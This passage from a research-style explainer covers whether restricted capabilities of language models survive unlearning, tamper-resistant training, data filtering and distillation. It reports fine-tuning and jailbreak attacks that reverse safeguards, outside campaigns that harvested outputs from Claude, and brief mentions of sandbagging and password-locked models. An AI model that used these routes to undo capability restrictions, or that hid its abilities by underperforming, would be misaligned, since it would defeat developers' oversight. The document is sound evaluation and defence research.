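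These results are compatible with those of Che and colleagues, who tested other unlearning methods and trained on genuine text. A model's own guesses are weak training data, especially after a developer has trained it away from the right answers. Unlearning may stop an attacker who has only those guesses to train on, but it gives little protection when relevant papers are easy to find. Even the more strongly unlearned model still gave about a third of the addresses, so the unlearning was also far from complete.

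### Training against future attackers

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) designed TAR, the only method in the table that resisted recovery, for this problem. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, they reasoned that a developer could train a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks before releasing it.

After an initial round of unlearning, the developer repeats a cycle 750 times. In each cycle, it fine-tunes the model on hazardous material for 64 steps, as an attacker might, and measures how well the attack worked. It then goes back to the weights from before the attack and adjusts them so that the same attack would work less well. Training minimises:

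λ₁ · L_tamper(attack(θ)) + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

θ is the model's weights, and attack(θ) is the weights after the simulated attack. L_tamper is low if the attacked model's next-word predictions on hazardous text are still very uncertain. L_retain keeps the unattacked model close to normal on other text, and the two λs set the balance between the two losses.

The choice of L_tamper mattered a great deal. When the team used it to make the attacker's errors as large as possible, the model learned to produce huge errors in the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker quickly caught up. Rewarding uncertainty instead kept the attacker from making progress at any point in the simulated attack.

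Tamirisa and colleagues tested the result with up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack, most of them 500 steps long. Without a defence, Llama-3-8B scored 70.5% on the biology questions. The TAR version scored 28.1% before the attacks and 35.2% on average after them, a recovered fraction of about 0.17. The RMU version rose from 31.2% to 64.9%, a recovered fraction of about 0.86.

The defence reduced the model's general ability, lowering its score on MMLU questions outside the restricted subject from 67.3% to 54.7%. A weaker setting kept that score at 62.5%, but attackers then reached 39.9% on the biology questions.

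The average over 26 attacks also overstates TAR's protection, because a real attacker would use whichever attack works best. Some attacks that differed from the simulated ones did considerably better than the rest, so TAR protects best against attacks that the developer has already thought of. In one experiment, the team left an attack out of the training cycle, and versions of it then raised the biology score to 58.7%, compared with 29.7% when the team included it.

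TAR was also much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning, attacks succeeded 63.9% of the time on the TAR version, compared with 72.5% on an ordinary model trained to refuse harmful requests.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-tested defences of this kind and warned against relying too much on them in their current state. They found that TAR's resistance at 1,000 steps depended on the order of the attacker's training examples. Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed this and traced it to a software fault. Their original tests had only used orderings already used in the model's own training.

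Qi and colleagues also found that some prompts could get past the safeguard. Tamirisa and colleagues attributed this to hazardous material that had slipped into the data meant to preserve general skills, and reported that the weakness disappeared when they cleaned the data and retrained. In their corrected results, TAR still consistently resisted nearly all the attacks for 500 steps. The claim that it resists hundreds of steps therefore still holds, but its resistance to longer attacks depended partly on chance.

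Che and colleagues found that their TAR model scored only 1.2 out of 10 on a test of conversation, compared with 7.8 for the original Llama, and often struggled to write fluently. Its low score after fine-tuning is less impressive because the model had also lost much of its ability to converse and write.

More recent defences have had mixed results. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares a new method, BECON, with the older RepNoise by repeating two fine-tuning attacks with three random seeds, which set the chance elements of training. In one attack, RepNoise's harmfulness scores were 15.7, 44.4 and 36.9, where lower is better, while BECON's stayed between 24.6 and 27.5. RepNoise would have looked like the stronger defence if only the first seed had been run. In the other attack, the two averages were almost equal, so BECON's main advantage is that its results are more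 predictable.

Defences against fine-tuning may also leave models open to easier attacks. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* reports two attacks that need few resources and no training. They raised the success rate against such defences from under 10% to between 16% and 97%, depending on the defence and the test.

### Leaving the material out

Changing the original training data has produced the strongest resistance to recovery. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch with the same design but different data. Each had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens, first general web text and then a smaller share with more science and instructions.

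They wanted to remove text about the dangerous side of biology, such as how researchers modify viruses. Since nobody can read hundreds of millions of documents, they used a two-stage filter:

1. A keyword list, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 relevant biology papers, flagged any document containing at least two of its terms. More than 90% of documents passed without further checks.
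2. A small text classifier read the flagged documents and returned those that looked harmless.

The strictest version skipped the classifier and deleted every document the keywords flagged, which was 8.4% of documents in the main training stage and 9.4% in the later one. A looser version used the classifier in the later stage and deleted about 5% of the documents there.

Before any attack, filtering was about as effective as circuit breaking. To rule out test-taking tricks, O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On a harder version that never showed the options side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their general abilities outside biology.

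The large difference appeared when the team fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology papers the filter had targeted, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models substantially resisted this training. This result is the source of the more than tenfold advantage over safeguards added later that the Singapore Consensus cites.

Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text showed an even clearer difference between the two approaches: it quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on what the filtered models knew about hazardous biology. The text presumably taught neither model much about the subject, so a slight change to the circuit-broken model's weights was enough to restore access to knowledge it still had. The filtered model had no such knowledge to recover. A business could therefore fine-tune a filtered model for its own purposes without accidentally removing the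 safeguard.

"Recovery" is a misleading word for a filtered model, because anything the model gains from fine-tuning is new. The recovered fraction then measures how quickly an outsider can teach it the subject. O'Brien and colleagues also trained and released a matching model without the filtering, so its score is a sound reference for full recovery.

The team also tried mixing false information about hazardous biology into the training data. This did not convincingly improve on filtering, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The models may have learned enough of the field's vocabulary from the documents to make better guesses.

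These were small models by current standards. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the standard biology questions, and they did not turn any of the models into assistants. A much larger model might infer missing facts from related material, or learn them faster from a few papers. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* says its author knew of no rigorous study of how resistance changes with model size.

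Filtering also seems to work better for some abilities than others. Other researchers had removed toxic text from training data, and O'Brien and colleagues found that a model trained this way did not consistently resist fine-tuning any better. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests, which a model can show without knowing specific facts.

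Cybersecurity probably falls somewhere in between. Particular attack techniques are precise knowledge, but finding a flaw in a program also takes general programming skill, which a developer can't filter out without ruining the model as a coding assistant.

### Supplying the missing facts

A model that never learned a fact can still use it if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new biology questions and asked each one with and without the summary of a paper that contained the answer. With the summary, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well.

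Circuit-broken models often failed even when the prompt contained the answer, because circuit breaking disrupts how a model processes the whole subject. Combining it with filtering therefore covers more kinds of attack than either does alone. But none of the defences worked when the team both fine-tuned the model and gave it the text containing the answer.

O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right paper could read it themselves, so the model adds little. This argument is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a project that requires combining dozens of papers, where a capable model could save a novice a lot of work.

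The same weakness can be useful for a model behind an API. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could keep the sensitive material in a separate database and connect it only for trusted users. Everyone else would get a model that had never learned it. A developer could in principle make the same division inside the model by confining hazardous knowledge to certain weights during training and deleting those weights from the public release. This would avoid training two models, but would work only if the knowledge had not spread to the remaining weights.

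### What each side pays

Unlearning takes developers little effort. Che and colleagues used at most 1,600 short passages of hazardous text for each method. Reversing unlearning takes even less effort, since a few dozen training steps or fewer were enough for most methods.

TAR takes far more computation than an ordinary attack. The developer runs 750 cycles of 64 simulated attack steps, 48,000 steps in total, and the model loses some general ability. An attacker may then need more than 500 steps to recover the restricted capability.

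Filtering took O'Brien and colleagues about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, or 2,880 chip-hours. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that costs around $5,800. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. The larger drawback is that filtering has to happen before pre-training, so a developer that discovers a dangerous skill in a finished model would have to start pre-training again.

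An outsider pays little for computing even when attacking a filtered model. Each 10,000-step attack ran for about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which would cost $68 at the same assumed price. The estimate in the forum post is about $200. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can afford 100 steps can usually afford 10,000.

They think good training material may be the real obstacle, and cite the more than $200,000 spent developing the WMDP benchmark. That figure probably overstates the cost of the attack they ran, because Li and colleagues gave it for a set of expert-written questions, which an attacker doesn't need. The biology texts came from published papers. The argument is stronger for truly dangerous information, which is harder to find and which few people could check.

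The effort is also unequal because every developer that wants this protection has to implement it, but only one outsider has to recover the skill. That person can publish the altered weights, and anyone who downloads them gets a model with the skill.

### Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic's attempt to weaken the cybersecurity skills of Claude Opus 4.7 during training is a commercial case of the same problem. In its announcement, Anthropic said only that it had "experimented" with this, which could describe an attempt that achieved very little. It did not give the method or the size of the effect. It might have removed hacking material from the training data, used an unlearning method, or given the model less practice at hacking during reinforcement learning. An outsider's chances of recovering the skill would be very different in each case.

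In later tests of Fable's filters, Anthropic's automated attacker completed 73% of its mostly simple tasks on Opus 4.7. This shows that the model kept a good deal of basic skill, but not how good it would have been at difficult tasks without the reduction.

Anthropic doesn't publish the weights of its Claude models, so outsiders mostly can't use the attacks that easily reversed unlearning in Llama. The prompt attacks in Che and colleagues' study are a fairer comparison, and they recovered far less. A reduction in capability that would be nearly useless in an open-weight model could therefore still work reasonably well in Opus 4.7.

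Anthropic could publish scores on the same test for a version trained without the reduction, the released model, and the released model after fine-tuning on good examples. Those scores would largely settle whether the skill is missing or only suppressed. The difference between the first two would give the size of the reduction, and the third would show how much of it was easy to reverse.

Two months later, Anthropic restricted Fable 5 with filters, which let it sell the full skill to approved customers without training and maintaining a second model. The choice of filters therefore doesn't mean that the experiment with Opus 4.7 had failed.

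## What survives in a smaller model distilled from a larger one?

Unlearning and data filtering remove one subject from a model, but a developer that releases only a distilled model withholds everything the small model failed to learn from the large one. Outsiders can't recover those skills by fine-tuning the small model, because it never had them. In recent experiments, small models learned a good deal from larger ones about long tasks with tools, but most remained far behind the larger models.

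### Learning from probabilities

Researchers call the large model the teacher and the small one the student. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean trained the student on the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible answer, including the wrong ones.

A model that chooses among several options computes a score, z, for each. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

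qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, which is normally 1. A higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly over the options. Training then works like this:

1. Give the teacher an example and compute its probabilities, p, at a high temperature.
2. Give the student the same example and compute its probabilities, q, at the same temperature.
3. Adjust the student's weights to bring q closer to p.
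4. If the correct answer is known, also push the student towards it, using its probabilities at a temperature of 1.

Written as a loss, this is:

loss = −T² · Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ − λ · log q(correct answer, at T = 1)

The number λ sets how much the correct answer counts. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results when the correct answer counted for much less than the teacher's probabilities. A high temperature weakens the teacher's influence on the student's weights, and the factor T² makes up for this.

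Suppose the teacher model is given a picture of a BMW and has three options. The comparison comes from Hinton and colleagues, but the scores are invented.

| Option | Teacher's score | Ordinary label | Teacher's probability at T = 1 | Teacher's probability at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 10 | 100% | 99.75% | 76.6% |
| Garbage truck | 4 | 0% | 0.25% | 17.1% |
| Carrot | 0 | 0% | 0.005% | 6.3% |

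The ordinary label records only that this is a BMW. The teacher's probabilities also show that a BMW looks more like a garbage truck than like a carrot. Suppose one student matches the teacher at temperature T = 4 and another swaps the probabilities for the truck and the carrot. Both give the BMW 76.6%, so training on labels alone would treat them as equally good. The distillation loss, −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ, is 0.68 for the matching student and 0.79 for the other, so distillation corrects the mistake.

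This extra information can help a smaller model a lot. On a test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. After learning from the large network's probabilities, the smaller one made 74. The recovered fraction is (146 − 74) / (146 − 67), or about 0.91.

### Learning from written answers

An outsider who uses the teacher through an API mostly gets text. The usual approach is to collect the teacher's answers and fine-tune the student to write the same words:

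loss = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | prompt, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here yₜ is the teacher's token at position t, and q is the probability the student assigns to it, given the prompt and the earlier tokens.

Each token shows which option the teacher picked but not how likely the others were. In the BMW example, someone who asked for the answer repeatedly at a temperature of 1 would see "garbage truck" about once in 400 answers and "carrot" about once in 22,000. Long answers partly make up for this, since an answer such as a computer program contains hundreds of the teacher's choices for the student to learn from.

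Developers of closed models also hide much of the reasoning that comes before an answer. Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano note in *CoT-Proxy* (2026) that companies such as OpenAI encrypt this reasoning and return at most a summary, to hinder distillation. A student model trained on the visible text therefore has to learn from the teacher's answers without most of the reasoning that came before them.

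### Small models that developers call distilled

*Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) describes small Mistral models in three sizes, with 14, 8 and 3 billion weights, which the company made through "iterative distillation" from Mistral Small 3.1 and Mistral Medium 3. Meta had earlier described its Llama 4 models in similar terms. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) states that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers, but it names no products.

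Google's wording is harder to interpret. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2026) describes the model as "based on Gemini 3 Pro", and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) describes the next version as based on the previous Flash-Lite. A developer could base a small model on a large one by distilling it, trimming its weights, or reusing its design and training data, so "based on" alone doesn't show that a model was distilled.

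### Long tasks with tools

Kopiczko and colleagues tested how much of a leading model's skill at long tasks a small model could learn from outputs available to outsiders. Their main teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and their students were two open-weight Qwen models that already reasoned well on short problems. They trained the students on Luna's actions and on the summaries of its reasoning that OpenAI's API returns, but not on the reasoning itself.

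The two tests were AppWorld, where a model operates everyday apps on a user's behalf, and SWE-bench Verified. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed. The last column gives the recovered fraction, where matching Luna's score counts as full recovery.

| Test | Student | Before | After | Luna | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | Qwen3-4B | 7.3 | 48.2 | 89.3 | 0.50 |
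| AppWorld | Qwen3-32B | 11.5 | 59.1 | 89.3 | 0.61 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3-4B | 2.7 | 27.8 | 88.2 | 0.29 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3-32B | 5.8 | 35.2 | 88.2 | 0.36 |

These are large gains for models that could barely do the tasks before, but on software repairs both students remained more than 50 percentage points behind. They did worse there than on AppWorld even though they had 2,970 successful transcripts to learn from, compared with 270 for AppWorld. The software results are less certain because they come from a single training run per student.

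The students were also less consistent than Luna. AppWorld groups its tasks into scenarios of about three tasks each. Luna completed every task in 82.1% of scenarios, while the larger student did so in only 33.9%, though it completed 59.1% of individual tasks.

Small differences in accuracy at each step can produce large differences over a long task. If any wrong step makes the task fail, a teacher that gets 99.8% of steps right completes about 90% of 50-step tasks. A student that gets 98% right completes only about 36% of them, although it would complete about 90% of five-step tasks. A distilled model can therefore look nearly as good as its teacher on short questions but much worse as an agent.

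How the student learns also matters. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs*, argue that imitating a teacher's complete transcripts leads to compounding errors, because the student ends up in situations the teacher never encountered. They let the student attempt each task and had the teacher correct only its earliest mistake, then added reinforcement learning. On 12 benchmarks, a student with 7 billion weights closed the gap with a teacher of 72 billion.

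*MENTOR* (2025) similarly reports that students that explored with rewards based on the teacher's work did better on new kinds of tool use than students that copied the teacher's transcripts. The students had between 1.5 and 8 billion weights, and the teacher had 235 billion. Copying seems to teach a student the particular tools in the examples better than it teaches tool use in general.

A distilled model may lose more factual knowledge than reasoning ability. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) reaches this conclusion for distillation at a stage between pre-training and post-training. For an outsider, missing facts are often easier to make up for than weak reasoning, because a search tool can supply them.

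### Hidden, missing or out of reach

A student that fails a task may still have learned the skill. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the digits they used to train a student, which then got 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test wrong. Most of these errors occurred because a single number in the network was too low, so the student answered "3" too rarely. When the researchers raised that number, the student got only 14 threes wrong, although it had never seen one in training. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits.

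The student already had the skill, because changing one number couldn't have taught it the shape of a digit. A student that never acquired a skill needs suitable examples to learn it. If the student is too small, it will fall short of the teacher even with plenty of good examples.

A distilled model can fall well short of its teacher even when it is the larger of the two. Kopiczko and colleagues also used an open-weight teacher, Qwen3.6-27B, which scored 69.3% on SWE-bench Verified. Qwen3-32B reached only 21.7% after learning from it, although the student has more weights than the teacher. Something other than size must explain much of the gap, such as the student's earlier training or the limited number of examples.

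Some of the students' failures may come from running out of context rather than from a lack of skill. Students distilled from Luna ran out on more than a third of their software tasks, compared with about 9% for Luna itself. A scaffold that manages context better might raise the students' scores without further training.

Fine-tuning can therefore recover a teacher's skill from a student only to the extent that the student has already learned it. The Qwen models improved because the researchers kept collecting training material from the teacher. Someone who downloads Ministral 3 but has no access to its teachers can bring out what the small model has learned or train it on other sources, but cannot extract the skills of Mistral Medium 3 that it never learned.

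### Unlearning before distillation

A developer that wants to keep a skill out of the student can remove it from the teacher's behaviour before distillation. The student may then never learn the skill, even if the teacher's weights still contain it.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this on small language models with 100 million weights. They wanted to remove Korean from a model that had learned both English and Korean. As an ideal for comparison, they trained a model of the same design on English alone.

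The researchers then trained two students to match the ideal model's probabilities, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both came to behave almost exactly like the ideal model. When fine-tuned on Korean for 500 steps, the student that started from the bilingual model relearned it quickly, while the one that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the ideal model did. Two models can therefore give nearly identical answers and still differ greatly in what fine-tuning will recover.

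In practice a developer has no ideal model to copy, so Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with unlearned models as teachers. They used three unlearning methods, including GradDiff and RMU. They also added a second task, where the model had to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division. Students that started from random weights relearned the unwanted skill much more slowly than models that had only gone through unlearning. In some cases they resisted relearning almost as well as a model trained without the material.

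How well distillation worked depended on how well the teacher had unlearned. In arithmetic, the RMU teacher still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems, and its score on addition and subtraction had fallen to 62%. The best teacher scored 1.3% on multiplication and division and 80% on addition and subtraction. The RMU teacher's student was less resistant than the other students, but more resistant than a model treated with RMU alone.

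Training a student from random weights is expensive. Lee and colleagues' cheaper method, UNDO, damages the unlearned model and then repairs it:

damaged weights = (1 − α) · unlearned weights + α · β · random noise

The value α sets how heavily the developer damages a copy of the unlearned model. At 0 the copy is unchanged, and higher values leave less of the original model in it. The developer distils the unlearned model into the damaged copy until the copy regains at least 95% of the performance the developer wants to keep. More damage makes the removed capability harder to recover, but the copy takes longer to repair.

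At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pre-training data, whereas filtering requires checking all of it. UNDO still takes far more compute than ordinary unlearning, but a developer that already plans to distil a small model would need little extra compute to unlearn the skill in the teacher first.

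The evidence is weaker for realistic skills. On the WMDP questions about biology and cybersecurity, UNDO made Gemma-2-2B more resistant to relearning but lowered its MMLU score by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained too little, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as the model was originally trained on. That is plausible, but nobody can be sure that the method works well on large models until someone runs the full training.

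The random start also limits how far these results apply to commercial products. A developer that makes a small model by trimming a large one starts from the teacher's weights, so the student may keep skills that its answers don't show, as the student that started from the bilingual model did.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Lee and colleagues found that a student can leave behind a skill its teacher still has. Cloud and colleagues found something that looks like the opposite in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), where a student picked up a trait that appeared nowhere in its training data. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) follows the same procedure:

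1. Instruct a model to love cats. This is the teacher.
2. Have it continue sequences of numbers, and discard any answer that refers to the trait.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the original model, without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
4. Ask the copy 50 questions such as what its favourite animal is.

A student model trained only on numbers sometimes says it loves cats. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud's team found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that the effect is most consistent when the teacher and student come from the same model.

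Researchers still disagree about the cause. One explanation is that the instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations in a certain direction, and training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activations in the same direction. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to low-rank fine-tuning, which saves computing resources by training a small set of added weights. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) describes other researchers who also found the effect only with low-rank training but saw this as a clue to how it works. It also cites a study in which ordinary language, unlike numbers, carried a trait between models with different designs.

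A student model can acquire a teacher's trait even without training on any text from the teacher. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student trained only on its own answers, which a judge model with a hidden trait scored. The student still acquired the trait, but the transfer stopped when the researchers removed the difference in scores between judges.

These findings are compatible with Lee and colleagues' because the students start from different weights. When the student is a copy of the teacher's original model, a small change that produces the teacher's numbers can also produce its preferences. A student with random weights lacks this link between numbers and preferences. UNDO falls between the two, since a lightly damaged copy still shares much of the teacher's structure.

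Transferring a preference is also very different from transferring a capability. The original model already contained information about cats, and the training only made it more likely to mention them. Speaking Korean or designing an experiment takes a great deal of information, so the transfer of a preference for cats through numbers is not evidence that expertise in virology could be transferred the same way. The result does mean that a developer that distils a model into a related one can't rely on reading the training data to find out which tendencies will pass on.

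### Outsiders who distil a product

Outsiders can also use distillation to get a restricted product's skills without breaking into it, by training their own model on its answers.

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them. The campaigns focused on coding, tool use and reasoning. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had also harvested outputs from OpenAI's models.

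Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports a larger campaign, attributing over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. The campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Also in September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory and described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy.

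Anthropic has a stake in how people read these figures, because it competes with the companies it accuses and presents their campaigns as a reason to keep export controls on chips. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much a copy gained. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that the benefits are "very jagged". They can be large where a lab has no way of its own to train a skill, but most distillation is rather benign work, such as refining data the lab already has.

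A filter on the product limits what a distiller can collect. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills but gave up after the safeguards degraded its attempts. Its staff switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because they judged those safeguards weaker. When Fable's filter sends a request to Opus, a distiller who keeps the answer is training on Opus's output, so the copy learns the restricted product's behaviour, including its gaps.

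A distilled model may gain general skill despite such a filter. Anthropic says its own research found that a model distilled from a leading one can help people achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the exchanges used to train it contain little about those subjects. This is plausible because better reasoning helps with almost any task. But Anthropic published no scores with the claim, so outsiders can't tell from it how much of the skill withheld by Fable's filters a copy would gain.

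### Defences against distillation

Fable 5 launched with a classifier for distillation attempts, which triggers a fallback to Opus like its other classifiers. Because a single request from a distiller can look ordinary, Anthropic also looks for patterns across accounts, such as tens of thousands of similar requests from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

Other measures protect Claude's reasoning. Claude now returns summaries of it, and the API encrypts the full version. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a further restriction, which stops users from changing the earlier parts of a conversation while reusing the reasoning that followed. Doing so is a common way to get the model to reveal its reasoning. The restriction began with new API accounts and covers all accounts on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. It requires some honest developers to change their software.

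In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported a reduction in harvested data of around 90% to 99%, based on early evidence. The company told reporters that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer tokens of reasoning, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). Anthropic also gave a false alarm rate below 0.1%, according to 杨's *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* (2026).

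Those are big reductions, but Anthropic can count only the harvesting it detects. Even a 99% cut would have left Alibaba with about 1.5 million exchanges. Kopiczko and colleagues' student models learned AppWorld from only 4,218 of Luna's steps, without access to its hidden reasoning. Copying one narrow skill is much easier than copying a leading model's general ability, so the defences may do more to slow a rival laboratory than to stop someone who wants a single skill.

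### A copy as evidence about the original

A distilled model's abilities are a poor guide to what is in the original's weights, because it may have learned them elsewhere. Zhipu, for instance, collected answers from another company's model and used Claude mainly to grade them. Kopiczko and colleagues tested their student models before training, so they could tell which abilities the models gained and which they already had. Outsiders rarely have such a baseline for a company's finished product.

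The same caution applies to a Qwen model that outsiders trained on Fable-style reasoning in June 2026. Anthropic says Alibaba had used Claude transcripts to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, so a model built on one of these could resemble Claude before any training on Fable's answers. A resemblance in style is even weaker evidence, because a student model can learn to lay out its reasoning like the teacher without reasoning as well as the teacher does.

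The larger model may still be able to do something that the smaller one can't. A filter might have blocked the relevant answers, the people distilling the model might not have asked for them, or the smaller model might have failed to learn from them.

Even a distilled model that copied the original's answers perfectly would not show whether the original still had a capability in its weights. Lee and colleagues' two student models behaved almost identically, but only one still had Korean in its weights. Distilling either student into a new model with random weights would have produced much the same copy.

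## How can testers tell a recovered skill from a newly taught one?

Fine-tuning can bring out a skill that a model already had or teach it a new one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a model with a hidden skill and a model without it may both score zero before training. Both may also score well afterwards.

Testers also can't tell a recovered skill from a newly taught one by the type of training alone. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) notes that good demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would never have produced by itself, while reinforcement learning may only make existing behaviour more likely.

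Testers can check how many examples the model needed and whether it also improved on material those examples didn't cover. They can put a comparable model through the same training. They can also check whether the original model ever succeeds when given many attempts.

### How few examples were enough

A model might answer the question "What is 2 + 2?" with "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". One example is enough to show it which kind of answer the tester wants, but not to teach it arithmetic. If a model improves greatly after very few examples, the examples probably showed it which of its existing skills to use.

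Donoway and colleagues turned this idea into a measure called excess description length. Before the model trains on each example, the tester records its loss, which is −log₂ of the probability it gives to the right answer. The tester then subtracts the trained model's average loss on new examples, and adds up the differences:

excess description length = Σᵢ (loss on example i before training on it − final loss on new examples)

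The result, in bits, is an estimate of how much useful information the model absorbed. Suppose two models start by guessing on four-option questions, which gives a loss of 2 bits, and both finish with a loss of 0.2 bits. The first gets there after a single example, so it absorbed 1.8 bits. The second improves steadily over 1,000 examples, and its loss averages 0.9 bits above the final level. It therefore absorbed about 900 bits and had far more to learn than the first.

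*Bits That Count* reports that, across tasks such as arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions, bringing out an existing skill took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* limited the number of trainable weights instead. Training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights, which can hold very little new knowledge, closed up to half of the gap between a pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one.

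However, a few examples can teach a simple skill, as the tic-tac-toe games in the sandbagging audit showed. A model may also improve rapidly partly because it learns a format, such as starting each reply with "The answer is". Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the answer.

If a model needs many training examples to show a skill, that is weak evidence that the skill was missing. Password-locked models needed a few hundred examples to recover their skill at multiple-choice questions, even though the researchers knew they had it.

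### Facts that the examples could not have taught

Someone who learns to multiply one set of numbers can multiply others too, so improvement on new problems doesn't prove that a model already had the skill. Unrelated facts are a better test, because learning that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 doesn't help anyone work out when Pac-Man came out.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, used such facts to find out whether unlearning removes knowledge or hides it:

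1. Choose facts that nobody could guess from one another, and divide them into a retraining set, T, and a test set, V.
2. Apply unlearning to both sets.
3. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T alone.
4. Test it on V.

If accuracy on V rises well above chance, the model must still have contained those facts, because T could not have taught them.

Their standard for complete removal is strict. If the right answer to a question had been different, the weights after unlearning should be no different. For example, nothing in the weights should indicate whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. In mathematical terms:

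I(U(θ); Y) = 0

U(θ) is the model's weights after unlearning, Y is the right answer, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another.

Deeb and Roger mainly tested Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing in each run. They used three unlearning methods: GradDiff, RMU, and training on wrong answers. They unlearned the facts from ordinary sentences but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, so that success did not depend on one wording. In the main results, they allowed unlearning to reduce the model's accuracy on other material by at most 5%.

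| Dataset | Contents | Where the model learned the facts | Accuracy on V after retraining, relative to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Events of the 20th century and their dates | Pre-training | At least 88% |
| MMLU | Exam questions, grouped into subjects with little overlap | Pre-training | At least 88% |
| WMDP-Deduped | 785 biology and cybersecurity questions, without near-duplicates | Pre-training | At least 88% |
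| Random Birthdays | Invented people and their years of birth | Fine-tuning by the researchers | High for RMU, below 35% for the other two methods |

The percentages in the last column include correct guesses, so they are not recovered fractions. For example, if the original model scores 80% and the unlearned model scores 25%, the score expected from guessing, then a relative accuracy of 88% after retraining means a score of 70.4%. The recovered fraction is (70.4 − 25) / (80 − 25), or about 0.83, which is still most of the lost knowledge.

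Retraining recovered much of the forgotten material from the Years dataset even after Deeb and Roger applied the unlearning method RMU so heavily that the model's accuracy on material it should have kept fell to 25%.

They also built a model that would certainly still contain the knowledge after unlearning. They taught it the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right. They then applied unlearning only to the second half, which could hide the birthdays but not erase them from the first half. Accuracy on the targeted birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the rest to 83%.

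In Deeb and Roger's ordinary birthday experiment, retraining first appeared to recover the unlearned facts, but the dataset accidentally gave some names more than one birthday. After a reviewer's question led them to the error, they removed the duplicates and repeated the experiment. Retraining then recovered little after GradDiff or training on wrong answers. Relative accuracy was below 35%, close to what guessing would produce, so these methods may have removed the birthdays.

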